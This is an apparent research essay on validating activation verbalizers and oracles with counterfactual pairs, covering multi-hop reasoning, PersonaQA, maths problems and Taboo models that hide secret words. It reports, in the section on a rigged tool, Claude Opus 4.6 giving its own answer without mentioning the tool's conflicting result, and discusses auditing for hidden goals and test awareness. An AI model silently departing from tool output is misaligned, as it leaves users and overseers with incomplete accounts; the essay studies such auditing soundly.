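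The experimenter has to compromise on how many tokens the oracle reads. In the backtracking test where the original oracle did better with 50 tokens than with one, Bauer and colleagues found that most of the gain came within the first 20. They recommend using at least 20 when comparing an oracle with a text-only baseline. A failure on only a few tokens, such as the neutral segments of the missing-information experiment, is therefore weaker evidence against an oracle than a failure on 20. But every token the oracle reads must be the same in both members of the pair, so a longer window requires a longer shared passage as well as a gap before it.

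Chat formats include some shared tokens: the markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's turn are the same in every conversation, and the target reaches them just before it answers. Karvonen and colleagues found these markers informative in two audits. When the task was to find a secret word, reading only the marker that opens the assistant's turn worked noticeably better than reading every token. When the task was to identify the user's gender, restricting the oracle to the last ten tokens, which include these markers, raised accuracy from 0.970 to 0.995. In both audits the secret came from fine-tuning the target, not from an edit to earlier text, so a positive control is still needed to show that the markers carry the attribute being tested. Jakkli and colleagues got poor results from the assistant token alone on politically sensitive prompts.

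A text-only baseline should receive exactly the words that the verbalizer reads, with the same question and options. The 25 per cent ceiling applies to it too, but its item accuracy shows how well the answers can be predicted from the question and the shared words. In the backtracking experiment, a language model given only the words being read answered none of 181 cases correctly. With the user's prompt added, it answered 51 correctly, so a good part of what an oracle might appear to read could be inferred from the problem itself.

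Jakkli and colleagues also gave the oracle 15 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible reasons for a backtrack, and it chose correctly 66 per cent of the time. A language model that saw little more than the word "Wait" scored 47 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the options themselves evidently helped. The oracle's lead over the language model amounts to about three questions.

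If the verbalizer beats this baseline, the hidden states gave it information beyond the words being read, but that information may be only the earlier words. The experimenter should therefore repeat the baseline with the preceding 20 tokens, then the preceding 50, and finally all of the earlier text. If the baseline matches the verbalizer with 20 tokens, recovering a short stretch of text would be enough to explain the verbalizer's score. If it needs the full text to match, inversion could explain the score only by recovering text as far back as the edit.

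## Asking for what the input implies but never states

A verbalizer could pass the allergy test by recovering one word, "nuts" or "fish", from earlier in the text. That would not be enough if the correct answer appeared nowhere in the input. The experimenter therefore edits a stated word to change an unstated intermediate result, which the target model would normally work out on the way to its output, and asks the verbalizer for that result.

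### The state containing Dallas

The usual example is a pair of unfinished sentences:

"The capital of the state containing Dallas / Oakland is"

A model can produce "Austin" by first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. When the input names Oakland instead, the same two steps give California and then Sacramento. The verbalizer reads the hidden state at "is", a word that both inputs share, and answers the question "Which US state is the model using to find its answer?" The answer key lists "Texas" for the Dallas input and "California" for the Oakland input.

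Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, call the unstated step the bridge entity. In their example, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They tested whether changing a prompt to refer indirectly to the bridge entity increased the model's internal recall of it.

Four imaginary verbalizers would answer the Dallas question like this:

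| Verbalizer | Dallas | Oakland | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers the text and copies from it | "Dallas" | "Oakland" | Fails |
| Knows geography but recovers nothing | "Texas" | "Texas" | Fails |
| Recovers the text and knows geography | "Texas" | "California" | Passes |
| Reads the target's intermediate result | "Texas" | "California" | Passes |

A text inverter that only copies can recover the city but cannot answer the question. A verbalizer that knows geography but has no access to the city can only guess. A single language model, however, can recover the city and then infer the answer, just as it could get from "United States" to "dollar". Asking for an unstated answer therefore rules out copying, but a verbalizer that recovers the text needs only one more easy step to answer.

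A verbalizer can also infer Texas if it recovers the target's next word, "Austin", from the hidden state at "is". The target predicts its next word from that hidden state, so by the last layers the hidden state must favour "Austin". Reading an earlier layer makes this inference less likely.

The target may also never have computed the intermediate result, for example because it memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin. "Texas" would then be a good inference from the text but a false report about the target. Few test items come with independent evidence on this point, but this sentence does. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the components inside Claude Haiku 3.5 that led to its answer, and found one for Texas that became active before the model produced "Austin". When they suppressed it and activated one for California, the model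 answered "Sacramento". Texas was therefore a step towards the answer, as well as something the model associated with Dallas.

In a public demonstration by Karvonen and colleagues, an activation oracle traces "multi-hop reasoning step-by-step". When the target answers correctly, such a trace looks the same whether the oracle read the target's steps or recovered the question and solved it itself.

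### When the target is wrong

Suppose the target misplaces El Paso, a Texan city on the border with New Mexico, and completes "The capital of the state containing El Paso is" with "Santa Fe", the capital of New Mexico. When asked for the state, a verbalizer that recovers the prompt and reasons correctly will answer "Texas", while one that reads the target's intermediate result will answer "New Mexico".

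If the experimenter pairs this sentence with the one about Dallas, a verbalizer that recovers the text and knows geography will answer "Texas" both times. The answer key follows the target model, so the expected answers are "Texas" and "New Mexico", and that verbalizer fails.

Cases that the target gets right cannot separate the two strategies, however many there are. Suppose a verbalizer reads the target's result in a share r of cases and otherwise recovers the question and solves it perfectly. If the target is right in a share p of cases, the verbalizer agrees with it in

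p + (1 − p) r

of them. With p at 90 per cent, a verbalizer that never reads the target's result still scores 90 per cent. On the target's errors alone, its score would be zero.

An error is useful only if it reveals which intermediate result was wrong. The answer "Santa Fe" suggests that the target's intermediate result was New Mexico. If the target had answered "Houston", it would more likely have identified Texas correctly but gotten the capital wrong, so the correct description would still be "Texas".

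The test also fails if the verbalizer makes the same error as the target, as the oracle in the car wash experiment probably did. To check for this, the experimenter can give the verbalizer the question as ordinary text, without a hidden state, and keep only the items it answers correctly. Letting the verbalizer write out its steps while the target has to answer at once also helps, since many questions are much easier with written working. Even then, a verbalizer might recover "Santa Fe" from the hidden state and infer New Mexico itself, so the position and layer at which the state is read still matter.

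Models often answer multi-step questions incorrectly when they don't reason in writing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46 per cent of two-step questions and 18 per cent of three-step questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 17 and 5 per cent. With the numbers from 1 to 300 included as filler, these scores rose to 60 and 34 per cent for Gemini and to 31 and 7 per cent for Claude. Gemini's scores may be too low, because the model has no setting that turns reasoning off and Redwood counted any response that included reasoning as wrong.

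### Solutions to problems that the target got wrong

The June 2026 post *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* applied this idea to mathematics. The targets were Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, each with a publicly released NLA, and Qwen3-8B with an activation oracle. They had to solve about 900 competition problems (about 600 from US middle schools and 300 from Hungarian high schools) without writing out any intermediate steps. Each prompt contained ten examples and stated the problem five times, which improved the targets' scores a little. The NLA then described the target's hidden state at the last token before the answer, taken from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

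Five runs of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description on whether it revealed the target's output, a solution method, intermediate values, a coherent line of reasoning or a mistake. The median was the final grade. The runs agreed almost perfectly about outputs (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.985, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about mistakes (0.517).

Gemma solved only 15 per cent of the problems and Llama 18 per cent, so many of their answers may have been guesses with no reasoning behind them. The post therefore concentrates on the 123 easiest problems, of which each model solved 45:

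| What the NLA's description contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's output, possibly among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The target's output as the clear favourite | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning towards the output | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

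The descriptions for Qwen2.5 were of little use. For Gemma and Llama, the descriptions often contained hints of reasoning before right answers but rarely before wrong ones. One would expect this if the verbalizers were recovering the problem and inventing a solution, because it is easier to invent reasoning that leads to a right answer than to a wrong one. But the targets may also have reasoned less coherently on the problems they got wrong, which would leave less to describe.

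The output may not yet have been determined at the layer the NLA reads. Linear probes trained on little data predicted the first token of Gemma's output about 80 per cent of the time at the last layer. At the NLA's layer, they did no better than always predicting "1", which was right 35 per cent of the time. Even a perfect verbalizer could therefore have missed many outputs.

The activation oracle wrote much clearer solutions. In this part of the experiment, Qwen3 filled its reasoning block with the letter x and then answered. The oracle read the hidden states from the start of the block to the token before the answer. One problem was to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Qwen3 correctly answered 105, and the oracle described pairing eight people into four couples, with the formula 8! / (2⁴ × 4!) = 105.

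When the oracle also received the hidden states over the problem text, it reliably produced convincing reasoning that led to the right answer. But it seemed to do so "just as often" when the target got the problem badly wrong. In those cases the target probably hadn't carried out a correct solution, so the oracle's solution must usually have come from elsewhere. Most likely, the oracle recovered the problem and solved it itself. The post gives no counts and covers only one oracle for a small model, so the rates are uncertain, but the oracle did follow the text when the text and the hidden state predicted different answers.

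The oracle showed signs of the same behavior when it had no hidden states from the problem text. In one problem, 128 students must form the smallest possible number of teams of at most eight. Qwen3 correctly answered 16, but the oracle described dividing 32 people into groups of eight and getting four. It had recovered the type of problem but not the number of students, and then solved a different problem.

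This kind of error can go unnoticed if both problems have the same answer. Qwen3 was asked how many whole cans of soup a dollar buys at 24 cents each, and it correctly answered 4. The oracle explained step by step how many quarters make a dollar, which is also 4. A grader that checked only whether the steps were coherent and ended in the target's output would have passed this explanation. The graders did make such mistakes, giving top marks for coherence to the solution with 32 people, and they graded about 15 per cent of the oracle's answers without reasoning first. The oracle's scores are therefore probably too high.

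### Looking for the cause of a wrong answer

The NLAs' descriptions sometimes fit the target's error better than they fit the problem's text. One problem is to count the three-digit numbers whose digits are distinct primes in increasing order. Choosing three of the four prime digits (2, 3, 5 and 7) gives four such numbers. Gemma answered 10. The NLA's description referred to the number of ways to choose 3 from 5, which is 10, as though Gemma had counted five prime digits. A verbalizer that recovered the problem and solved it correctly would have chosen 3 from 4. But one that recovered the general topic and Gemma's output could have found a combination that equals 10.

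Of Gemma's 763 wrong answers on the whole dataset, only two had descriptions identifying a mistake that explained the answer with reasonable confidence. In one, the problem asked for the smallest n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561, which is the smallest Carmichael number, a composite number that passes a common test for primes. The NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers.

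Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake without the description, which makes the match less impressive. Gemma also mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten attempts when it had to invent a description from the problem and the wrong output. More generally, when Opus tried to diagnose Gemma's errors with and without the NLA's descriptions, all three judges rated its two diagnoses as definitely the same in 61 per cent of cases. A text-only baseline for the target's errors should therefore receive the wrong answer as well as the problem, since the wrong answer alone may reveal the cause.

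Steering gave a similarly weak result. The experimenters corrected the mistaken phrases in the description and used the reconstructor to turn the change into a vector. When they added this vector to Gemma's hidden state, Gemma answered 6. They then tried such corrections on 65 problems that seemed suitable and got the right answer in 11, compared with 10 when they used vectors from a random other problem. Almost any disturbance of the hidden state apparently worked as well as correcting the supposed mistake.

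The post also built a large counterfactual set from the soup problem by changing the price of a can, which changed the number of cans. For all three NLAs, the average hidden state of these variants was closer to the true hidden state than the NLA's reconstruction was, so the fraction of variance explained was below zero. Gemma's NLA still distinguished the variants to some extent, Llama's did so less clearly, and Qwen2.5's seemed not to distinguish them at all. An NLA whose errors are larger than the effect of changing the price cannot be relied on to report a computation that depends on the price.

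### The oracle that kept answering 10 and 12

In the arithmetic test from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the target answered with its written reasoning turned off, and the oracle read either the whole prompt or only the chat markers just before the answer. The oracle's answers included 10 and 12 for every problem, even when the true answer was as different as 138 or −8369.

The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, lists this among three tasks where text inversion "cannot help". That is true of simple copying, because the answer is not in the prompt, but an oracle that recovered the numbers and the operation could do the sum itself. So when the oracle failed after reading the whole prompt, it had failed both to work out the answer this way and to read the target's result.

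Jakkli and colleagues add that the oracle might have had a constant bias towards certain numbers, with the correct answer close behind. They did not check this, but one could by comparing the probability the oracle gives each answer across problems. If −8369 became much more likely on the problem whose answer is −8369, the hidden state would have influenced the oracle's probabilities, even though the oracle still output 10.

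Oddly, this oracle failed at arithmetic, although the Qwen3-8B oracle in the June post solved word problems. The two experiments used different problems and questions. The June oracle may have succeeded because its prompt told it to show each step, which let it work out the answer itself. An oracle that simply read a finished result from the hidden state would not need to show steps. An experimenter could test this explanation by asking the same oracle about the same problems with and without that instruction.

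### Concepts that a sentence completion requires

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces a larger benchmark of unstated intermediate results, with 1,200 counterfactual pairs. Each of the 2,400 sentences to complete implies a concept without naming it. For example, one sentence describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The completion is "event horizon", but the benchmark scores whether a method can find "black hole" in the hidden state.

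Concept Lens first guesses candidate concepts, then checks each one against the hidden state. It starts with an existing lens, a tool that ranks single tokens by how strongly a hidden state promotes them. The target model is given the original sentence and completes phrases that begin with highly ranked tokens, such as "black", to produce a list of candidates. To score a candidate, the method runs the target model on a neutral text containing it, derives a vector from the result, and compares that vector with the original hidden state. A test item succeeds if the right concept ranks in the top ten at any layer in a middle band.

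Across five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, Concept Lens succeeded on 36.6 per cent of sentences with one underlying lens and 54.5 per cent with another, compared with 21.7 per cent for an earlier method with a fixed list of concepts. Success at any layer counted, which gave each method many tries, but a random ranking succeeded less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so luck contributed almost nothing.

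The candidates are weak evidence about the hidden state, because the target sees the sentence when it proposes them. Given the sentence and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9 per cent of the time. The scoring step is more informative. Gong and colleagues replaced the hidden state with the one from the other sentence in the pair and found that the ranking shifted towards that sentence's concept. The candidates were the same in both runs, so they could not have caused the shift.

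A hidden state might still resemble the vector for "black hole" because both contain associations with gravity and light. To test whether the target model uses the concept, Gong and colleagues removed its vector from the hidden state and added the one for the paired sentence's concept. The paired sentence's answer then entered the target's ten likeliest next tokens in 27.6 to 60.9 per cent of trials, depending on the model and the lens. In 15.7 to 59.4 per cent of trials, the original answer also dropped out of the top ten. Both changes occurred together in at most 1.6 per cent of trials with random vectors of the same size. The concepts therefore affected the output in many trials, but far from all. Gong and colleagues concede that a model might complete a sentence without representing the implied concept, so a miss is hard to interpret.

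Some of the Concept Lens examples also address the possibility that a decoder is working back from the model's output. One pair consists of two versions of a puzzle, one with consistent premises and one with contradictory premises. Llama 3.1 8B answers "Noor is the youngest" to both, but Concept Lens ranked "youngest person" highly for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" highly for the other. In another pair, two counting problems both have the answer 6, but one involves combinations and the other permutations, and Concept Lens distinguished them. No method could have told the inputs in either pair apart from the output alone. However, these are only a few illustrative examples, and a careful reader of the input text could also have noticed the contradiction or the type of counting problem.

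### A wrong tool result and an imagined Russian

In two case studies of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found NLA descriptions that differed from what a reader of the text would expect. In one, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code execution tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

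The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had already worked out 491 and returned to that result instead of using the tool's. A verbalizer that copied the latest result from the text would have given 492. But the original problem was also in the text, and a verbalizer that started as a copy of Opus could presumably solve it, so a mention of 491 does not rule out text inversion followed by calculation. The claim that Opus returned to a stored answer is harder to infer from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked it with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal component contributed to an output. Components for "ends with 91" were active over the original problem, before the tool returned anything, and contributed more to the final answer than the component for the tool's result. This supports the explanation independently of the NLA.

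The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. Their inference depends on where the mentions appeared, so an experimenter who read only one token could have missed it.

In the other case, early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in a foreign language to prompts written entirely in English. In one conversation, the model answered in Russian. The NLA's descriptions had repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker, starting before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian.

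The edit to "vodka" forms a counterfactual pair in which the experimenter expects no change, and it shows that the Russian reply did not depend on that word. The descriptions of tokens before "vodka" could not have depended on it, because the target model processes text from left to right. In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the relevant language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. A general tendency to mention languages is therefore a poor explanation for these early mentions.

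Text inversion also explains this case less well than it explains the arithmetic one. Someone who recovered the English prompt and reasoned sensibly would have little reason to conclude that the user was Russian. As with El Paso, the target had made a mistake and the description matched it. The researchers later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language, which explains the habit. But a verbalizer copied from a model with the same defective training might draw the same odd inference itself. Giving the verbalizer the conversation as ordinary text and asking for the user's native language would test this.

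### Enough to rebuild a hidden state, but false

Šekrst and Geld use the Dallas case to support their argument that a description can be sufficient to rebuild a hidden state without being faithful, meaning correct about the role the state plays in producing the output. Their main example is a description of a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and supposedly represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The words identify the state, so the claim about a decision may add nothing to the reconstruction. A false claim, for instance that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would worsen the reconstruction only to the extent that its wording changed the rebuilt vector.

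For Dallas, Šekrst and Geld compare "the state where Dallas is" with "the Lone Star State", a nickname for Texas. A reconstructor that retained only the idea of Texas would score both equally, but only the first phrase indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin. They acknowledge that this is idealized, since a real hidden state contains more than the idea of Texas and the two phrases would not produce identical vectors.

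Both phrases are true, so the example shows that a sufficient description can leave out the explanation, but not that it can be false. Suppose we add the false description "The writer lives in Texas and wants to visit the capital." The US state is right, but everything else in it is made up. If the reconstructor retained only Texas, this description would do as well as the others.

A counterfactual pair has the same weakness. Suppose the invented writer moves to California when Oakland replaces Dallas. A judge who looks only for the name of the US state will pass both descriptions. The pair would expose a description that contained "Florida" both times, but not a false story that includes the correct state. The intervention by Lindsey and colleagues also tests the story. Replacing Texas with California changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", as it should if Texas is a step towards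 the answer. If the model had only associated Texas with Dallas, the answer should have stayed "Austin".

In the June post, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw ten examples of NLA descriptions and then invented new ones from the problem statements alone. A single invented description usually produced a worse reconstruction of the hidden state than the NLA's description, but the best of ten matched it. Choosing the best of ten requires the true hidden state, so the comparison slightly favours the invented descriptions. It still shows that a description written without access to the hidden state can reconstruct it as accurately as the NLA's description does.

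Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. They deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, which suggests that reconstruction rewards truth somewhat. But deleting false claims related to the text also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones, and both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right topic, and that true claims do better because they are usually the closest. They also point out that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, although a reward for truth should have lowered it. All the deleted claims concerned the input text, so the experiment does not show how the reconstructor treats claims about the target's reasoning.

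Another objection is that editing a description can change what the target does. Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the line break included this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the description's references to rabbits with references to mice, converted the change into a vector and added it to the hidden state. The couplet's ending then matched the edit about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that "mouse" leads the reconstructor to a different region of vectors, which shows that the word picks out a state but not that the description is right about what the state does. Unlike the reconstruction score, the steering experiment did test this, through the target's output.

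The Dallas intervention also has limits, as Šekrst and Geld note. The components for Texas and California belong to a stand-in network trained to imitate Claude, but the answer "Sacramento" came from Claude itself. Tracing them takes a lot of work for each prompt. The experimenters also knew which answer to expect, because anyone can look up the capital of California. When an NLA reports that a model suspects it is being tested or has a hidden goal, there may be no comparable answer to check the report against.

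## Keeping the input fixed and changing what the model knows

When a verbalizer reports something that the input never mentions, an experimenter needs an independent way to check it. One way is to train the fact into the target model. Two copies of the target are trained on different facts about the same invented person and then process the same sentence, and the verbalizer describes a hidden state from each. The verbalizer can't get both answers right just by recovering the sentence, because the sentence is the same for both copies but the correct answers differ.

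### One text, several sets of weights

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of the two copies. For an input x, the hidden states are h₁ = f(x; θ₁) and h₂ = f(x; θ₂), and the key y(θ) now depends on the weights. The verbalizer passes if V(h₁, q) = y(θ₁) and V(h₂, q) = y(θ₂). A verbalizer that recovers only x is subject to the 25 per cent ceiling on pair accuracy.

More copies lower the ceiling. Suppose m copies have m different correct answers, and a verbalizer that knows only the text gives the i-th answer with probability pᵢ. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so its average accuracy is

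(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m ≤ 1/m,

and its chance of being right about every copy is at most (1/m)ᵐ. With three copies, the limits are 33 per cent and about 4 per cent.

The experimenter holds the input, question, layer and reading position constant and varies only the model's weights. This removes the need to match words for length, frequency and associations, but changing the weights introduces other confounds.

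Fine-tuning usually changes more than the intended fact. A target model trained on hundreds of biographies of a person also becomes more likely to write biographies. Comparing two fine-tuned copies whose training texts differ only in the facts, instead of comparing one copy with the original model, removes most of this effect.

The verbalizer may also read the altered target poorly, since it was normally trained to read the original model. If it fails to report the fact, the experimenter should check that it can still report something stated in the text. The test also depends on the target recalling the fact while it processes the shared sentence, which training on the fact does not guarantee.

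### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues built a test of this kind, PersonaQA, around 72 invented people. Each has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts in all. The target model learned the facts by training on these texts.

There are three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the stereotypes that go with the name. In the shuffled version, the names stay the same but the attributes move between people. In the fantasy version, both names and attributes are made up. The paper gives these examples:

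| | Original | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mohammad Aziz | Mohammad Aziz | Gravos Brixuna |
| Country | Pakistan | France | Veloria |
| Drink | Kashmiri chai | Pisco sour | High Mountain Martini |
| Music | Classical | Alternative rock | Melodic Fusion |
| Sport | Cricket | Skiing | Zephyrball |
| Board game | Scrabble | Ticket to Ride | Lexical Read |

Shuffling varies the facts stored in the weights, just as crossing names with cities varies the facts stated in the text. A separate copy of the target model learned each version of the facts. Each copy then processed the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", or the same sentence with another name, and the verbalizer had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for". The name was the only useful information in the input.

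The table shows the accuracy of the verbalizer trained on LatentQA, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. The last column shows how often its answers about the shuffled target matched the facts of the original version, which that target had not learned.

| Attribute | Original target | Shuffled target | Shuffled target, original facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
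| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The shuffled target had learned that Mohammad Aziz is from France, but the verbalizer nearly always named the country that the name suggests. It was right about the shuffled target only 3 per cent of the time, so pair accuracy cannot exceed 3 per cent if each person's two countries count as a pair.

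The 0.94 also works as a positive control, because it shows that fine-tuning had not made the target's hidden states unreadable. To name the stereotypical country so reliably, the verbalizer must have recovered the name, or at least its likely origin, from those states. Oddly, the verbalizer matched the original facts better with the shuffled target (0.94) than with the target that had learned them (0.72). A verbalizer that read the targets' knowledge would do the reverse. The gap may come from how each round of fine-tuning happened to alter the hidden states.

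Comparing the verbalizer with a text-only baseline would have wrongly suggested that the verbalizer had read the target's knowledge. On the original version's countries, the baseline scored 0.36, half the verbalizer's score, and with Ministral 8B it scored 0.03 against the verbalizer's 1.00. The Ministral verbalizer's score fell to 0.01 on the shuffled version, so it too had been relying on names. Li and colleagues explain that the baseline scored low because it often refused to answer or gave chatty replies that ran past the 20-token limit.

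Patchscopes, the untrained method, seemed to do better on two attributes of the shuffled version, scoring 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games. But it gets many tries per question, and there are few popular sports and board games. Li and colleagues imitated this advantage by asking an ordinary Llama each question repeatedly, without giving it any hidden state, and accepting any correct answer. The Llama scored 0.19 on both attributes, so most of Patchscopes' apparent success was luck.

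On the fantasy version, both methods scored 0.00 for every attribute, even though the target had learned much of this material. When Li and colleagues prompted it directly, its accuracy ranged from 0.50 for board games to 0.92 for music genres. Still, the zeros are weaker evidence than the 0.03 for shuffled countries, where the answers are ordinary words. To answer "Zephyrball", the verbalizer has to spell out a word it has never encountered, and it might fail at that even if it could tell that the hidden state referred to some unusual ball game.

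### When the verbalizer knows more than the target

Li and colleagues next gave the verbalizer the missing vocabulary. They made a larger fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten values for each attribute. They trained the target on all 200 people. They trained the verbalizer on 160 of them before training it on LatentQA, then tested it on the remaining 40.

The verbalizer now averaged 0.24, with scores from 0.15 to 0.33 depending on the attribute. Patchscopes, run with the newly taught model, averaged 0.35, and a logistic probe trained on the target's hidden states averaged 0.25. Taken alone, these scores could mean that the verbalizer had always been able to read the target and had only lacked the ability to put what it read into words.

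The reverse test makes that unlikely. The same verbalizer read hidden states from an ordinary Llama that had never learned anything about these people. The verbalizer averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes averaged 0.37, both slightly higher than when the target knew the facts. The two tests may not have used the same people, but there is no sign that the target's knowledge contributed anything.

Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero in the reverse test, and that this one was reporting facts from its own training. The second claim may be too specific. With ten possible values, a random guess is right 10 per cent of the time, and a guess at a common value more often. Before its LatentQA training, the verbalizer scored 0.97 on the sports of the people it had been trained on, so if it had recovered a name it had learned and recalled the sport, it should have done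 far better than the 0.26 it scored on sports in the reverse test. It may mostly have learned which answers exist in this invented world and guessed among them. Running it with no hidden state would separate recall from guessing. Either way, the correct answers did not come from the target, which did not contain them.

### Activation oracles and shuffled facts

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with activation oracles. Because Li and colleagues' dataset was not public, Karvonen and colleagues built their own, with 100 people and 500 texts about each, and shuffled every attribute so that nobody kept their original value. They chose the shuffled version because it removes the stereotypes but keeps ordinary vocabulary. Each oracle had been trained only on hidden states from the original model, and then read hidden states from a copy fine-tuned on the invented facts.

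On the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with an untrained verbalizer to about 14 per cent with the full set of training tasks. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent, but every mixture of training tasks gave about the same result on that model.

An accuracy of 14 per cent is low, but probably better than guessing. Many attribute values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving one such value would be right 3 to 5 per cent of the time. Guessing from the name would not help, because the shuffling removed each person's stereotypical value. Also scoring the oracle's answers against the unshuffled facts, as Li and colleagues did, would show how often it still relied on the name.

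The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Li and colleagues' verbalizer was trained only on LatentQA's questions about system prompts. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for Qwen3-8B also did poorly when trained only on those questions. Most of its improvement came from adding other training tasks, especially predicting nearby words. That task encourages text inversion, but here it improved answers that can't be found by inverting the text. Learning to extract more from a vector apparently helps even when the information did not come from the text.

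It is unclear how well a perfect decoder could do. The fine-tuned targets correctly answered over 80 per cent of open questions about the people, but only about 55 per cent of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing would score 50. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may not represent the facts robustly. On the yes-or-no questions, the oracles for Llama and Qwen were more accurate than the targets themselves. This suggests that the hidden states contained information the targets could not use in that format. An oracle could therefore correctly report what the target was taught without predicting what the target would say.

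### One text, three secret words

The clearest success so far comes from models trained to play a game like Taboo, in which each model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* used twelve of these models, built from four base models, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". Each was fine-tuned with a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the base model. The NLA for each base model read the fine-tuned copies without retraining.

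Four prompts asked for the secret, and none contained any of the three words. For each base model, the prompts and chat markers were the same whichever word the model was hiding. These are the shares of token positions whose descriptions named a secret word:

| Base model | Own word, all positions | Own word, shared text only | Another copy's word, shared text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
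| Gemma 3 12B | 25.8% | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The NLAs named a copy's own word at least four times as often as either of the other two words, and on three of the base models at least 50 times as often. A verbalizer that used only the text would name each word equally often for all three copies, so text inversion cannot explain this result. The targets' hints cannot explain it either, because the shared text comes before the model's reply and a hidden state does not depend on later tokens. The word itself appeared in only 3 of the 384 full transcripts.

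At one position in the question "What is the secret word in this text?", the description for Gemma 3 12B mentioned the moon with one adapter, "ship" with another, and snow, ice and weather vocabulary with the third. The descriptions reflect the right word, but part of the account around it is invented. All three refer to some kind of quiz or word puzzle, and the first describes the text as listing trivia about the moon, although the prompt contains no trivia.

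The percentages are rates per position, so most descriptions do not name the word. An auditor who reads many of them has a good chance of seeing it, but still has to recognize it as the secret among everything else the descriptions mention.

Karvonen and colleagues had used the same game to test an activation oracle, with 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B that each hid a different word. By the 1/m limit, a verbalizer with access only to the prompts would average at most 5 per cent if each copy counts equally. The oracle scored 21 per cent, and the best earlier interpretability method scored 4 per cent.

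These results make the shuffled-facts test look like the harder problem. A Taboo model has a single secret word, and fine-tuning may leave traces of that word in every hidden state, whatever the input. Because narrow fine-tuning can leave easily readable traces, Karvonen and colleagues made general conversation 90 per cent of the Taboo models' training data to reduce them. A PersonaQA target has to retrieve one of hundreds of facts when a particular name appears. Success with a secret word therefore shows that the verbalizer can report something from the target's weights, but is weaker evidence that it can report what the target is retrieving at a given moment.

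### Subtracting the original model

If the same text goes through a fine-tuned target and the original, the experimenter can subtract one hidden state from the other and give the verbalizer the difference,

Δ = h(x; θ_fine-tuned) − h(x; θ_original).

Subtracting one state from the other removes much of what they have in common, including information about the text. But an NLA has trained only on whole hidden states, so it isn't obvious that it can interpret a difference. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* first tested whether NLAs can handle vector arithmetic, using analogies such as king − man + woman, which should give "queen".

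When the NLAs for four models read the combined vector at the position of the words themselves, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions named the expected word and almost none named the subtracted word. In the analogies where the last added word ("woman" in this example) never evoked the answer by itself, the combined vector still produced the answer in 77 to 82 per cent of descriptions. The arithmetic itself therefore affected the descriptions, which is a reasonable basis for applying the method to differences between models.

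That test used 20 Taboo models for each of the four base models. Differences between the fine-tuned and original states revealed the secret word for most of them. Hit rates need to be compared with how often the same word is mentioned for models with other secret words, because "book" was often mentioned falsely with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The three-word experiment includes this comparison, and its false-positive rate on the shared text never exceeded 2.8 per cent.

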